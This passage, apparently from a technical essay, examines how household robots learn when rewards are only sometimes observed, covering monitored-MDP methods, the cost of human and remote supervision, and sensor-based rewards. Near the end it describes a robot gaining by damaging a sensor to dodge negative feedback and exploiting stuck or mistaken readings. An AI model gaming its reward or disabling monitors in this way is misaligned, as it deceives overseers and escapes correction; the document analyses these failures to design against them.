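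| Two value functions, used in sequence | Best policy | Best policy | Reaches the goal but never switches monitoring off |
| Reward model | Best policy | Best policy | Best policy |

Counting ⊥ as 0 causes the same trouble as in the three-state example. It does little harm in *Simple*, where the robot gives up 0.2 to be monitored at the goal because it then sees a reward of 0.8 instead of an apparent 0. In *Penalty*, it makes a cell with a reward of −10 appear to have a reward of 0. Other constants fail too. If ⊥ counts as −10, the worst possible reward, the robot always seeks monitoring. If it counts as +1, the best possible reward, the robot never asks for monitoring and never goes to the goal, because wandering unmonitored appears to earn +1 on every step.

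If the robot skips the update, the values of actions taken without monitoring never change, so its behavior depends on their starting values. With a low starting value, such as −10, the robot soon rates asking above not asking, so it asks on every step and is penalized each time. With a starting value of 1, it never asks and moves at random.

Using two value functions avoids both problems. One, $Q^E$, estimates future environment rewards and changes only when the robot sees an environment reward. The other, $Q^M$, estimates future monitor rewards and changes on every step. Because $Q^E$ leaves out the monitor, a penalty the robot saw while monitored still counts when monitoring is off.

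It is difficult to choose an action from two estimates. The joint version picks the combination of actions with the highest total, $Q^E + Q^M$. In the top-left cell of *Button*, with monitoring on, $Q^E$ is highest for moving down, which starts the safe path. $Q^M$ is highest for moving right across the penalty cells, because that ends the attempt and the monitoring charges soonest. The total is highest for moving up or left, so the robot walks into the wall.

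This happens because each estimate assumes a different plan from the next step onwards. Suppose a robot stands between two doors. One door gives a reward of 1 from the environment, and the other gives a reward of 1 from the monitor. Using either door ends the task, so each is worth 1. Waiting is worth 0.99 under $Q^E$, which assumes that the robot will use the first door next, and 0.99 under $Q^M$, which assumes that it will use the second. Waiting therefore scores 1.98 in total, so the robot waits forever.

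The sequential version first picks the environment action with the highest $Q^E$, then the best monitor action to go with it. The two plans no longer conflict, but pressing the button is an environment action that doesn't bring the robot closer to the goal, so the robot never presses it and incurs a penalty of 0.2 per step until it reaches the goal. Parisi and colleagues prove that this version finds the best policy if monitoring never gives the robot a reason to change how it does the chore. The proof doesn't cover robots that have to go out of their way to find their owner or reach a switch.

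With a reward model, the robot adds the predicted environment reward to the monitor reward and updates a single value function. It can then weigh a detour to the button against the negative monitor rewards it would avoid. The prediction depends only on the environment, so the robot still predicts a penalty for entering a penalty cell when monitoring is off.

A method that fails in a world of nine cells is unlikely to work in a kitchen, so the experiments are good evidence against the other four rules. They are much weaker evidence that a reward model would work in a kitchen, because all three worlds are tiny, with 36 combinations of cell and move, and meet the conditions under which a reward model provably works.

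### Why a table of averages is enough

The reward model here is the table of averages from the plant-watering example. For each environment state and action, the robot keeps a count $N$ of the rewards it has seen and their average $\hat R$. When it sees another, it updates both:

$$N \leftarrow N+1, \qquad \hat R(s^E,a^E) \leftarrow \frac{(N-1)\,\hat R(s^E,a^E) + \hat r^E}{N}$$

On every step, whether or not it saw a reward, it then updates its value estimate, where $s$ and $a$ stand for the environment and monitor states and actions together:

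$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\hat R(s^E,a^E) + r^M + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Suppose the owner has caught the robot flooding the fern three times and given ratings that average −0.8. A fourth rating of −1 moves the average to (3 × (−0.8) − 1)/4 = −0.85. If the robot later floods the fern while nobody is home, the count and the average stay the same.

Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to the best policy in any Mon-MDP with a finite number of states and actions that meets three conditions:

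1. From any combination of environment and monitor states, the robot can eventually get to any other.
2. For every environment state and action, the monitor will show the reward at some point if the robot keeps exploring.
3. The monitor is *truthful*, which means that it shows either the real reward or ⊥.

Kazemipour's thesis has a stricter version of the second condition, in which the monitor must show each reward infinitely often, because a finite number of ratings can't determine the average of a reward that varies.

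As in ordinary Q-learning, the learning rate also has to shrink, and the robot must never quite stop exploring, although it does so less and less. The proof in outline:

1. The robot visits every combination of states and actions infinitely often, because it keeps exploring and can always get everywhere. It therefore sees the real reward for every environment state and action infinitely often.
2. The average of those rewards approaches the true average.
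3. A return is a sum, so replacing each reward in it with its average leaves the expected return unchanged. In the limit, a robot that uses $\hat R$ is therefore solving the original problem.
4. What remains is ordinary Q-learning with a reward on every step, which converges to the best policy.

The owner can be out most of the time under these conditions. They only have to see each kind of action occasionally, because the ratings stored in the table also apply when they are away.

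The theorem holds only in the limit, so it doesn't show how long learning takes. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* lists the lack of stronger guarantees as one of the shortcomings of the early Mon-MDP algorithms. To measure the delay, Parisi and colleagues compared the reward model with a learner that has the same monitoring costs but always sees its reward. They also ran both with slight random noise (standard deviation 0.05) added to the environment reward, and tried three harder monitors. The table shows the average number of steps before each learner settled on the best policy.

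| Task | Always sees reward | Reward model | Always sees reward, with noise | Reward model, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97 | 160 | 6,703 | 10,790 |
| Penalty | 353 | 445 | 5,686 | 9,793 |
| Button | 612 | 662 | 5,640 | 11,312 |
| Five monitors, one of them on at random | 1,568 | 2,146 | 23,087 | 56,346 |
| Monitor that soon switches off for good | 1,911 | 2,109 | 26,977 | 58,790 |
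| Monitor with a limited battery | 2,157 | 2,252 | 20,197 | 47,342 |

Without noise, the reward model needed 4 to 65 per cent more steps. In that case, the robot can rely on a reward after seeing it once. With noise, the reward model took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long, and on the harder monitors it failed to find the best policy in up to 3 of 100 runs.

With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal one step later lowers the return by only about 0.01, so noise of 0.05, though small next to a reward of 1, can hide the difference between a good route and a slightly longer one. Averaging 25 ratings reduces a typical error from 0.05 to 0.01, which is probably why the robot needed so many more steps. People's ratings vary much more than this.

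The monitor that soon switches off is the most like an owner about to leave the house. It is on at the start of each attempt and has a one-in-five chance of switching off at every step, so it lasts about five steps on average. Parisi and colleagues attribute part of the delay to the robot trying actions at random. The robot would do better to use the few monitored steps to try actions whose rewards it hasn't yet seen.

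### Tasks that no robot could learn

If the monitor never shows some rewards, it may be impossible for any learning method to find the best policy. Parisi and colleagues call two Mon-MDPs *indistinguishable* if, under every policy, the robot would have the same chance of seeing any given sequence of states and observed rewards in both. For example, if the monitor always returns ⊥ in place of the reward for one cell of a grid, a grid where that cell is worth +1 is indistinguishable from one where it is worth −1.

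A Mon-MDP is *solvable* if at least one policy is best in every Mon-MDP that is indistinguishable from it, and *unsolvable* otherwise. The grid with the unreadable cell is unsolvable, because the robot should walk over the cell if it is worth +1 and around it if it is worth −1. More data can't help, because a learning method that gets the same observations in both grids will arrive at the same policy, which is wrong in one of them.

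A solvable task can still contain rewards that nobody ever sees, as long as they don't affect the choice of policy. If a robot must start every day by rolling off its charger, the reward for that step doesn't matter, because every policy includes it. Kazemipour's thesis uses a narrower definition, under which a task is solvable only if the robot can eventually rule out every set of rewards except the true one.

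The extreme case is a *hopeless* Mon-MDP, a term that comes from partial monitoring. It is indistinguishable from every other Mon-MDP with the same states, actions, transitions and monitor rewards. For example, if the monitor returns ⊥ everywhere, the robot learns nothing about the chore, and, as Mohammedalamen and Bowling put it, any policy could be the best one. The robot can only collect monitor rewards, so if asking has a monitor reward of −0.2, it will learn to stop asking.

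In most unsolvable tasks, the robot can still learn something useful. In the grid with one unreadable cell, for example, it can learn to walk to the visible +1, which is better than standing still. Parisi and colleagues suggest that it treat the unreadable cell as though it were bad and go around it.

### What a real home breaks

The requirement that the number of states be finite is easy to meet, but it doesn't ensure that a robot can learn in a practical amount of time. The ten-by-ten room with eight plants has a finite number of states, but a robot that visited a new one every second would need over 2,000 times the age of the universe to visit them all. The noisy version of *Button* took about 300 steps for every combination of cell and move.

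A robot in a home can also do things that it can't undo. If it breaks a vase that the owner inherited, no sequence of actions leads back to the state in which the vase was whole, so the first condition fails. The proof also assumes that the robot keeps trying every action in every state forever, including the ones that break vases, which no household would accept.

Truthfulness fails whenever people rate something other than what the action is worth. The people who trained the virtual dog did this when they graded it on improvement, and so does the owner who sees a clear floor and doesn't know about the toys under the sofa. Averaging more of that owner's ratings won't correct the inflated value. Parisi and colleagues think their truthfulness condition may be stricter than necessary, since earlier research showed that a designer can alter rewards in certain ways without changing the best policy.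 But the owner's mistake does change the best policy, because it makes sweeping the toys under the sofa look better than boxing them.

Kazemipour's thesis singles out the condition that every reward is sometimes visible as too strict for real tasks. Sensors may cover only part of a home, supervisors may never be there in the evening, and training before delivery may leave out situations that come up later.

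Whether it matters that nobody supervises the robot in the evening depends partly on what the designer counts as a state. Ratings given for a dry fern at noon also cover a dry fern at nine in the evening, unless the state includes the time of day. Some chores, such as drawing the curtains at dusk, only come up when nobody is there to rate them.

A robot whose owner judges its actions only sometimes may face either of two very different problems. If the owner sees every kind of action now and then, the robot can keep a table of the average reward for each action in each state, assuming only that the average is the same when nobody is watching. If the owner never sees some actions, waiting longer won't help, and the robot has to guess their rewards from judgements about other things.

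## What continuous human supervision costs

An owner who misses most of what the robot does could stay and watch, or pay somebody else to. The third premise of the argument is that this costs too much. That claim can be checked for human supervisors, because several groups have recently reported how long people spent supervising robots and how much the robots improved.

### Where the time goes

Someone supervising a robot has to watch it, judge the result, take over when it gets stuck, and put everything back so that it can try again. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey of robot training data, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) write that every hour of real-robot data needs hardware, an operator and a reset.

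Watching takes the most time because it lasts as long as the robot works, even when nothing goes wrong. Judging can be much quicker, but it interrupts people. Suppose a home robot works for four hours a day and finishes something every four minutes. An owner who takes ten seconds to rate each result spends ten minutes a day on it, spread over 60 interruptions. In a monitored MDP, the designer would give each request a negative monitor reward and would have to guess how negative it should be.

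*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists fatigue, inconsistent response times and labour costs among the reasons to take people out of robot training. The paper doesn't measure any of these, but someone who has watched a robot arm miss a socket for an hour may well react more slowly than at the start.

### An hour or two per skill

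*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a training system in which a skilled supervisor watches a robot arm learn by trial and error and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or goes wrong. Seven of the skills it learned, used in assembling a computer and a shelf, took between 1 and 2.5 hours each, and the robot then succeeded in every test of them. Robots that only imitated people, with the same amount of human data, succeeded in 26 to 95 per cent of tests, depending on the skill.

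Training all seven skills took 11 hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the supervisor's time would cost $220, plus some preparation, which is not much compared with the price of a robot.

As part of the preparation, Luo and colleagues trained a classifier, a network that predicts from camera images whether a task is complete. Its output served as the reward during the robot's training. To train the classifier for each task, an operator steered the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which usually took around five minutes. The classifier was generally more than 95 per cent accurate on test data, but correcting its mistakes sometimes required more examples.

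HIL-SERL already used a learned reward, which needed only minutes of human judgement. People spent hours watching and correcting the robot. A reward model for chores would likewise save the household from judging the results, but somebody would still have to help the robot when it got stuck. Teaching a classifier what one family means by a tidy desk would also probably take longer than five minutes, because that is harder to judge than whether a memory card is in its slot.

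In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran HIL-SERL on five tasks of their own, and a person controlled the robot for an average of 54 per cent of the training steps, ranging from 39 per cent for moving a ring to 77 per cent for folding a towel. The supervisor also needs some skill. Luo and colleagues found that the robot improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They warn against repeatedly steering it all the way to success, because the robot then overestimates how well its own actions will turn out.

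In TIDE, a more recent system by Gu and colleagues, the operator had much less correcting to do. Training took less than an hour for each of the four tasks, including resets and computing but not the initial setup. In the attempts they kept for the screwdriver-bit task, a person controlled 3.69 per cent of the steps, or about 48 seconds out of 21.6 minutes. The trained robot then completed 80 per cent of the task's two milestones, picking up the bit and inserting it, without help. On all four tasks, it got further than it had before the session, and further than a robot trained on the same amount of extra demonstrations.

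The difference from HIL-SERL is partly because TIDE starts with a large pretrained model that has already learned from demonstrations of the task, so people had done some of the work earlier. The 48 seconds of steering also considerably understate the operator's time, because the operator had to be there for the whole session. An employer would have to pay for up to an hour.

Updating the robot's policy during the session didn't clearly reduce the human time needed for a given result. Gu and colleagues also collected the same duration of supervised practice with a fixed policy and trained on it afterwards. Final performance was similar, although the improvements came later.

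### Ninety-six robots and a lunch break

One person can supervise several robots if they only have to judge the robots' attempts. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning from Fleet Experience* with up to 96 two-armed robots that shared a policy. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the scene and watched for danger, but they didn't correct the robots' movements. The policy learned to imitate the successful attempts, training most on the parts that resembled the moments before a failure.

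In the largest run, the robots packed a phone and its accessories into a box. They made 9,834 attempts in one working day, over about 660 robot-hours. The success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, measured over 120 trials on two robots not used in training.

Reaching 79.2 per cent had already taken a good deal of human work. Averaged over the study's five tasks, robots trained on demonstrations alone succeeded 36.3 per cent of the time. Human corrections raised this to 81.0 per cent, and practice with only success-or-failure verdicts raised it to 97.3 per cent. Corrections, which take more human effort than verdicts, produced the larger gain, although the last few percentage points are often the hardest to achieve.

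Verdicts and resets also take labour. The fleet completed 24 attempts a minute, so if each attempt needs a minute of a person's time, the work occupies 24 people all day, or one for every four robots. At $20 an hour, the 9,834 attempts would cost about $3,300 in wages. If each attempt needs only 20 seconds, eight people can do the work for about $1,100. Neither estimate includes watching for danger. On average, 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any time. Faults took up only 1.3 per cent of robot time, so most of the idle time went on other pauses, such as resets. The whole fleet also stopped from noon until one while its operators had lunch.

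A household does some of this resetting without meaning to, by using the plates again and wearing the clothes. But it has only one robot, and small fleets did badly in this study. Training with eight robots made the policy worse on two of the tasks, perhaps because they didn't produce enough varied successes to learn from. The manufacturer would therefore have to pool attempts from many homes. Pooling makes sense for skills that households want performed the same way, such as getting a phone into its box without dropping it, but it would be less useful for deciding where each family keeps the phone.

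### Software that steps in

Since watching and correcting take up most of the time, some researchers have tried to automate them. Liu and colleagues found that when people stepped in during HIL-SERL training, the arm was usually hovering in one place, moving away from its target, or about to hit something. They wrote rules for these situations, based on a recording of one successful attempt, and called the system AutoSERL.

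As the robot works, AutoSERL compares the position of its hand with a section of the recorded path that moves forward over time. If the hand is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in that section, and that point lies ahead of the hand, the system guides the hand back to within 5 millimetres of the path. If the robot makes almost no progress for 20 steps near its target, the system moves it to a safe position and replays part of the recording. Once the robot succeeds in an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the system permanently stops helping. Without this last rule, a robot learning to open a drawer improved for a while and then got worse, because it had come to rely on the help.

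With AutoSERL, the robot succeeded 50 times out of 50 on each of six tasks, including inserting a plug and hanging up a spoon, after 8 to 45 minutes of training. HIL-SERL, which has a person help during training, took 6 to 70 minutes to match that, and AutoSERL was at least as fast on five of the six tasks. A robot that started with 20 demonstrations but got no help during training succeeded at most 20 times out of 50 after the same training time as AutoSERL.

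AutoSERL still needed a person to record the demonstration, choose two recovery points on it, and mark the outcomes by hand. HIL-SERL used a classifier to judge outcomes but needed a person to correct the robot, which AutoSERL did with software. The conditions in AutoSERL's main tests were also easier than those in a home, because the objects started in the same place every time and every task involved a held object and a single target.

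Lin and colleagues replaced the fixed rules with an agent that learns when to help. Their system, UniIntervene++, repeatedly chooses among three ways of controlling the robot: the policy that is still learning, a controller that steers towards a demonstrated path, and a program that plans the task from the estimated positions of the objects. Using either of the last two carries a penalty, which encourages the agent to leave the learning policy in control when it can manage. The system also withholds help at regular intervals to test the learning policy, and lengthens these tests when the policy passes several in a row.

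They compared it with HIL-SERL, AutoSERL and UniIntervene, an earlier version whose recovery behaviour stays fixed during training:

| Method | Average success on five tasks | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

AutoSERL did worse here than on its designers' own tasks, and people had to control a third of the steps while it learned to fold a towel. A single recording doesn't cover every kind of failure. In one attempt, the gripper closed without catching the ring, and AutoSERL guided the empty gripper along the rest of the path. UniIntervene++ reopened the gripper and tried again.

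Software and people together controlled 56 per cent of the steps in training the robot with UniIntervene++, and software did nearly all of this. When Lin and colleagues removed the task-planning program, the robot never succeeded at either of the two tasks they tested. A household that invents its own chore would need to obtain a task plan for it.

A person still has to override the robot when it is about to do something unsafe, mostly early in training. The ring task took 131 minutes to learn, and a person controlled the robot for 0.3 per cent of steps, or about 24 seconds. If that person has to stay beside the robot throughout, their time costs about $44 at $20 an hour, the same as if they had steered the whole time.

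### How many robots one person can serve

To save money, the supervisor has to be able to do something else while the robot manages on its own, such as helping other robots. Suppose a robot works alone for $a$ minutes on average and then needs $h$ minutes of help. One person can serve at most

$$N_{\max} = \frac{a+h}{h}$$

robots. If a robot needs two minutes of help in every ten, then $a = 8$, $h = 2$ and the limit is five. At $20 an hour, supervision would cost $4 per robot-hour.

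This assumes that the robots never need help at the same time. In practice they would, and some would have to wait. Factory planners have the same problem when one mechanic looks after several machines. If the lengths of the working periods and the calls for help vary randomly (following exponential distributions), the chance that the operator is free at any given moment is

$$P_0 = \left[\sum_{k=0}^{N} \frac{N!}{(N-k)!}\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^k\right]^{-1}$$

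where $N$ is the number of robots. The average number of robots making progress, either alone or with help, is $(1-P_0)(a+h)/h$. For two minutes of help in ten, this gives:

| Robots per operator | Average wait for help | Robots making progress | Time operator is busy | Wages per hour of robot progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.00 | 20% | $20.00 |
| 2 | 0.4 min | 1.92 | 38% | $10.40 |
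| 3 | 0.9 min | 2.75 | 55% | $7.28 |
| 4 | 1.6 min | 3.45 | 69% | $5.80 |
| 5 | 2.5 min | 4.00 | 80% | $4.99 |

With five robots, the operator is idle a fifth of the time, yet a robot that calls for help waits longer than the help takes. If the average wait has to stay under a minute, one person can serve three robots. Longer waits are acceptable when a robot is handling laundry, but perhaps not when it is holding a wine glass over a stone floor.

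Switching between homes also takes time. If the operator needs half a minute to work out what they are looking at, each robot needs the operator for 2.5 of every 10.5 minutes, and the limit falls from 5 robots to 4.2 even if no calls overlap.

The calculation also assumes that robots can detect when they need help. If a robot can't detect that it is failing, someone has to watch it all the time, and the ratio returns to one person per robot. In the fleet experiments, where Yu and colleagues trained robots with human corrections, adding robots eventually stopped improving the policy on the two phone tasks and made it worse at assembling a stool. They suggest that the operators may not have been able to monitor and correct so many robots, though changes in the data could also explain the results.

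### Remote operators in the home

At least one company now offers households a paid supervisor for their robot. In October 2025, the robot maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid it promotes for chores such as folding laundry and tidying shelves. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch announcement, gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month for a subscription that ships later. 1X promises the first deliveries in 2026, mainly in the United States. If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it through the work, which is also meant to help it learn.

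1X's order page, *NEO*, calls this "Scheduled Expert Mode" and describes it as remote supervision for complex tasks. Owners can also steer the robot themselves with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset. The page promises early owners only "basic autonomy", with more to come.

Press reports suggest that the operators play a larger role. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*, a summary of launch coverage, reports that operators in the United States carry out most tasks by remote control. It also cites a hands-on *Wall Street Journal* test in which the robot was slow, made many mistakes and did nothing autonomously. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, *Fortune*, 2026) reported in February that NEO still needed help. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* adds that 1X had not specified which functions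 would be fully autonomous at launch.

In July 2026, 1X demonstrated improved hands in a video of its robot screwing in light bulbs and picking grapes. Engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely, according to a *Wired* interview summarised in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026). Vargas (2026) wrote in *Home robots can already walk* that the new hands were impressive hardware, but that everyday chores would also require reliable autonomy.

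That month, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of the year, with operators controlling it at first. On 25 October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described the robot as already on sale for $20,000 and controlled by an operator in a VR headset. "On sale" can mean little more than a reservation, since 1X takes orders with a refundable $200 deposit.

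The subscription price limits how much operator help 1X can afford to provide. If an operator costs $20 an hour, the $499 monthly fee pays for about 25 hours, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left to cover the robot itself. Booking sessions in advance lets the company keep its operators busy without making customers queue. But if an operator has to steer throughout a session, they can help only one robot at a time, and the company loses the savings from sharing operators among robots.

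Continuous operation would be far more expensive. Four hours a day at $20 an hour comes to $29,200 a year, which is more than the robot costs. For the same hourly wage, a household could hire someone to do the chores in person, probably faster.

A human operator does not guarantee good work either. Yu and colleagues had six people control their robots remotely and scored them by the same rules as the trained policy. The operators packed the phone successfully in 75 per cent of trials, compared with 98.3 per cent for the policy. The rules were strict, since one missed grasp could fail some steps, but a household might be just as strict about how a robot handles its glasses.

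1X also gets data from these hours. According to 钟, its business model is to put robots in homes early, with people as a backup, so that it can collect data and gradually make the robots more capable. If so, much of the cost of supervision is an investment, which only makes sense if the robots come to need less supervision.

### Whether the cost is temporary

There is good evidence that robots need less help as they learn a task. In HIL-SERL, the operators intervened often at the start and less as the robot improved. In TIDE, the share of steps under human control, averaged over the five most recent attempts, fell after the early part of the session.

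But people may also give less feedback for their own reasons. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers stopped once they saw no more room for improvement. The HIL-SERL operators cut back as part of the method. Gu and colleagues caution that their figures don't separate the effect of learning from other changes over the session, which could include operator fatigue.

Software doesn't get tired or bored, so a drop in its interventions is more convincing evidence that the robot is improving. AutoSERL intervened less and less during training, although its thresholds for intervening never changed. When UniIntervene++ trained a robot on the ring task, the learning policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent, and its success rate without help rose from 0 to 88 per cent.

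If a robot's need for help fell from two minutes in every ten to two in every hundred, one operator could in principle serve 50 robots at a cost of 40 cents per robot-hour, and the third premise would no longer hold for corrections. It already looks doubtful for teaching a single skill, which takes an hour or two of paid time in the laboratory. The premise is much stronger for ongoing supervision, especially if someone has to watch each robot in case it fails without calling for help.

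The evidence for a decline comes from single tasks, practised for a few hours in a fixed setting. Gu and colleagues didn't test whether the robot kept its skills long-term, and in a home, new objects keep arriving and old ones get moved. Even at 98.3 per cent success, a robot that makes 60 attempts a day fails about once a day. An operator with 50 robots can't watch for these failures, so the owner, a sensor or an automatic judge would have to detect them.

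A paid operator also can't supply every kind of judgement. Someone at 1X can see that a towel has fallen on the floor and pick it up, but only the family knows whether it wants its towels folded in halves or thirds. The robot can't learn that preference by having better hands, or from more hours of remote supervision unless the operator asks the family.

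## Sensors in place of people

*Instrumentation* means installing sensors to measure whether a robot did a task well. Laboratories have long used it to give robots a reward on every step without anyone watching. The third premise of the argument is that instrumentation would cost too much in a home.

### From a reading to a reward

A sensor measures a quantity such as moisture, an angle or a weight, and somebody has to write a formula that scores the reading. For a moisture probe in a pot, the formula might give +1 when watering brings the soil from below 30 per cent moisture to between 30 and 60 per cent, and −1 when watering takes it above 60 per cent, though a cactus would need different thresholds.

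In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (2016), researchers attached a motion sensor to the back of a door so that robot arms could learn to pull it open. Their reward had three parts:

$$r = -c_1\,d(h,e) + c_2\left[d_i - d(q_o,q)\right] - c_3\,u^{T}u$$

Here $d$ measures distance. The first part penalises the robot for keeping its gripper $e$ away from the handle $h$. The second compares the measured orientation $q$ with that of an open door, $q_o$. This part grows as the door opens, and the constant $d_i$ makes it zero when the door is closed. The third penalises large motor commands $u$. Two robots practising in parallel learned the task in about 2.5 hours and then opened the door in all 20 trials.

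Zhu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built motors into a valve, a box and a door. Each motor measured how far a robot hand had turned the object and turned it back for the next attempt. For the valve, the reward was minus the remaining angle, with a bonus of 10 within 0.1 of the target and a further 50 within 0.05. If those angles are in radians, the reward per step is −1.57 when the valve is halfway through its half-turn and almost 60 when it is within about 3 degrees of the target. The hand learned to turn the valve in about 7 hours, flip the box in 4 and open the door in 16.

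Sensors can also stand in for a quantity that is hard to measure directly. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) taught a humanoid 56 centimetres tall to walk on a treadmill while a robot arm held it by elastic ropes. A robot on a treadmill stays in one place, so the team adjusted the belt to match its pace and used the belt's speed $v$ in the reward:

$$r = \exp\left(-100\,(v - v^{\text{target}})^2\right)$$

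With a target speed of 0.15 metres per second, walking at 0.10 metres per second earns a reward of 0.78 and standing still earns 0.11. A force sensor on the arm also helped to detect falls, and the arm then lifted the robot back up. Twenty minutes of this training doubled the robot's walking speed.

A sensor may be needed only during training. In *FlowVLA*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a scale under a container while people steered a robot to pour water into it. They used the recorded weights to train a network that estimates how much the robot has poured from camera images, joint positions and forces at the wrist. The robot then poured without the scale. It missed the requested weight by 13.1 grams on average, and in 53.7 per cent of attempts it completed the whole task with a final weight within 10 per cent of the target. The scale provided training labels rather than a reward,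 but the same approach would let a manufacturer buy one scale for the laboratory instead of one for every kitchen. However, Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for each pairing of container and liquid, using between 202 and 758 demonstrations.

Some Roomba robot vacuums already have a sensor that detects debris hitting the inside of the machine, and they go over a spot again if there is a lot of it. This reading controls what the vacuum does next, but a designer could also use it as a reward.

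In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that most successful experiments of this kind relied on instrumentation for rewards, for resetting the scene and for locating objects. They called installing sensors for rewards "a highly manual process" and argued that robots outside the laboratory would have to learn without such instrumentation. In their own experiments, a robot hand learned unattended, using a camera and example images of the finished task. It took 17 hours to learn to turn a valve and 5 to learn to move beads on an abacus. Learning with the motorised valve had taken 7 hours, but the two set-ups differ too much for the gap to show how much the sensor helped.

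### When a sensor is cheaper than a person

A sensor costs money to buy and maintain, covers one place and usually measures one quantity. A person takes time over every judgement but can judge almost anything. Suppose a household buys $N$ sensors at a price $p$, each lasting $L$ years and needing upkeep worth $u$ a year. The alternative is for a person to make $J$ judgements a year, each taking $t$ hours, at $w$ an hour. Sensors are cheaper when

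$$N\left(\frac{p}{L} + u\right) < J\,t\,w$$

Suppose eight plants each have a $15 moisture probe that lasts two years and needs no upkeep. The probes cost $60 a year. An owner who instead spends ten seconds a day on each plant uses about 8.1 hours a year, worth $162 at $20 an hour.

The $15 price is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend much on it. Prices vary, and some wireless probes also need a hub. Adding a $40 hub that lasts four years, plus five minutes a year per probe for cleaning and a new battery, raises the total to about $83. With no hub or upkeep, the probes would have to cost about $40 each to lose their advantage.

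The number of judgements matters more. Many houseplants need water only about once a week. If the owner checks a plant only after the robot has watered it, eight judgements a week cost $23 a year, much less than the probes. Probes become cheaper above 1,080 judgements a year, or about three a day. If the robot needs continuous readings, including at night and when nobody is home, probes are far cheaper than a person.

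With forty plants, the probes cost $300 a year and ten-second daily checks cost $811, so the ratio stays the same. But people can check several plants at a glance. If an owner can walk round all forty in two minutes, the daily check costs $243 a year, which is cheaper than the probes. At $7.50 a year, a probe is worth buying only if the daily check it replaces takes more than 3.7 seconds.

Moisture probes don't help with a new chore such as folding towels. The household would need other sensors, and someone would have to work out how to score their readings, whereas the owner could start judging towels the same afternoon. If the scoring took an engineer 40 hours at $75 an hour, it would cost $3,000, which is too much for one home but only 30 cents each for 10,000 homes.

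Software is starting to reduce the engineering cost. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and had them write programs to tell the two apart. For inserting a pin into a hole, an agent wrote a test that combines camera images with the gripper's height and estimates of force. People reviewed the tests during set-up, and other robots could then reuse them. The agents then improved the robots' policies without human help, in some cases until a robot had inserted 50 pins in a row. The robot stations already had the sensors they needed, so the main expense was working out what the readings meant.

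The third premise is therefore weak when a judgement is frequent and concerns a single quantity, especially if many households need the same judgement. It is stronger when the judgement is rare or the chore can go wrong in many ways.

### Water on the floor

Mohammedalamen and Bowling's simulated robot gets a reward of −0.2 each time it waters an empty patch of floor. A probe in a pot doesn't detect these spills. Suppose each dry plant watered earns 1, and a careful robot waters five plants and spills nothing, while a hasty one waters six in the same time and spills fifteen times. The careful robot's true total is 5, and the hasty one's is 6 − 3 = 3. A reward based only on the probes gives them 5 and 6, so a robot trained on it learns to hurry.

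The household could add leak detectors. The simulated room has 92 squares of bare floor, and putting a detector on each would cost $690 a year, assuming the same price and lifetime as the probes. That is over four times as much as the owner's daily check. Hu and colleagues had a similar problem with their humanoid, since they had no measurement of the force under its feet. They suggested putting a force plate beneath the treadmill.

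A camera could cover the whole floor, but software still has to recognise a spill in the picture. *HomeLoop* (2026) is a simulated home in which an AI agent works with cameras, wearable devices and a robot. The agent can ask for labels of the objects and people in an image, but fire, smoke and water have no labels, so an agent that relied on labels would miss a puddle visible in the image. Some researchers replace dedicated sensors with a network that judges images. *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016) did this for door opening, and used the door sensor only to train a robot for comparison.

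### Dead batteries and gamed readings

If a probe with a flat battery sends nothing, the robot receives ⊥ and can fall back on a reward model. A probe that keeps sending its last reading is worse. In Mohammedalamen and Bowling's simulation, a fully dry plant needs two waterings, and any more are penalised. Suppose the probe sticks at "fully dry" and the robot waters the plant ten times before the soil starts to dry again. The observed rewards total +10, but the true rewards total 2 − 8 = −6. This breaks the truthfulness condition in Parisi and colleagues' proof. A second probe might help, as might a rule that the robot treat any reading that doesn't change after watering as unreliable.

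Parisi and colleagues warn that a robot shouldn't treat damaging a sensor as a good way to avoid negative feedback. A robot that counts an unobserved reward (⊥) as 0 would appear to gain by breaking a probe before flooding a wet plant, but one with an accurate reward model would not.

A camera can also mislead when something blocks its view, including the robot's own arm. The coding agents in *ENPIRE* had to check whether a robot had threaded the strap of a zip tie through the tie's head. From one angle, a strap in front of the head can look as though it goes through, so the finished test used two cameras to prevent false positives.

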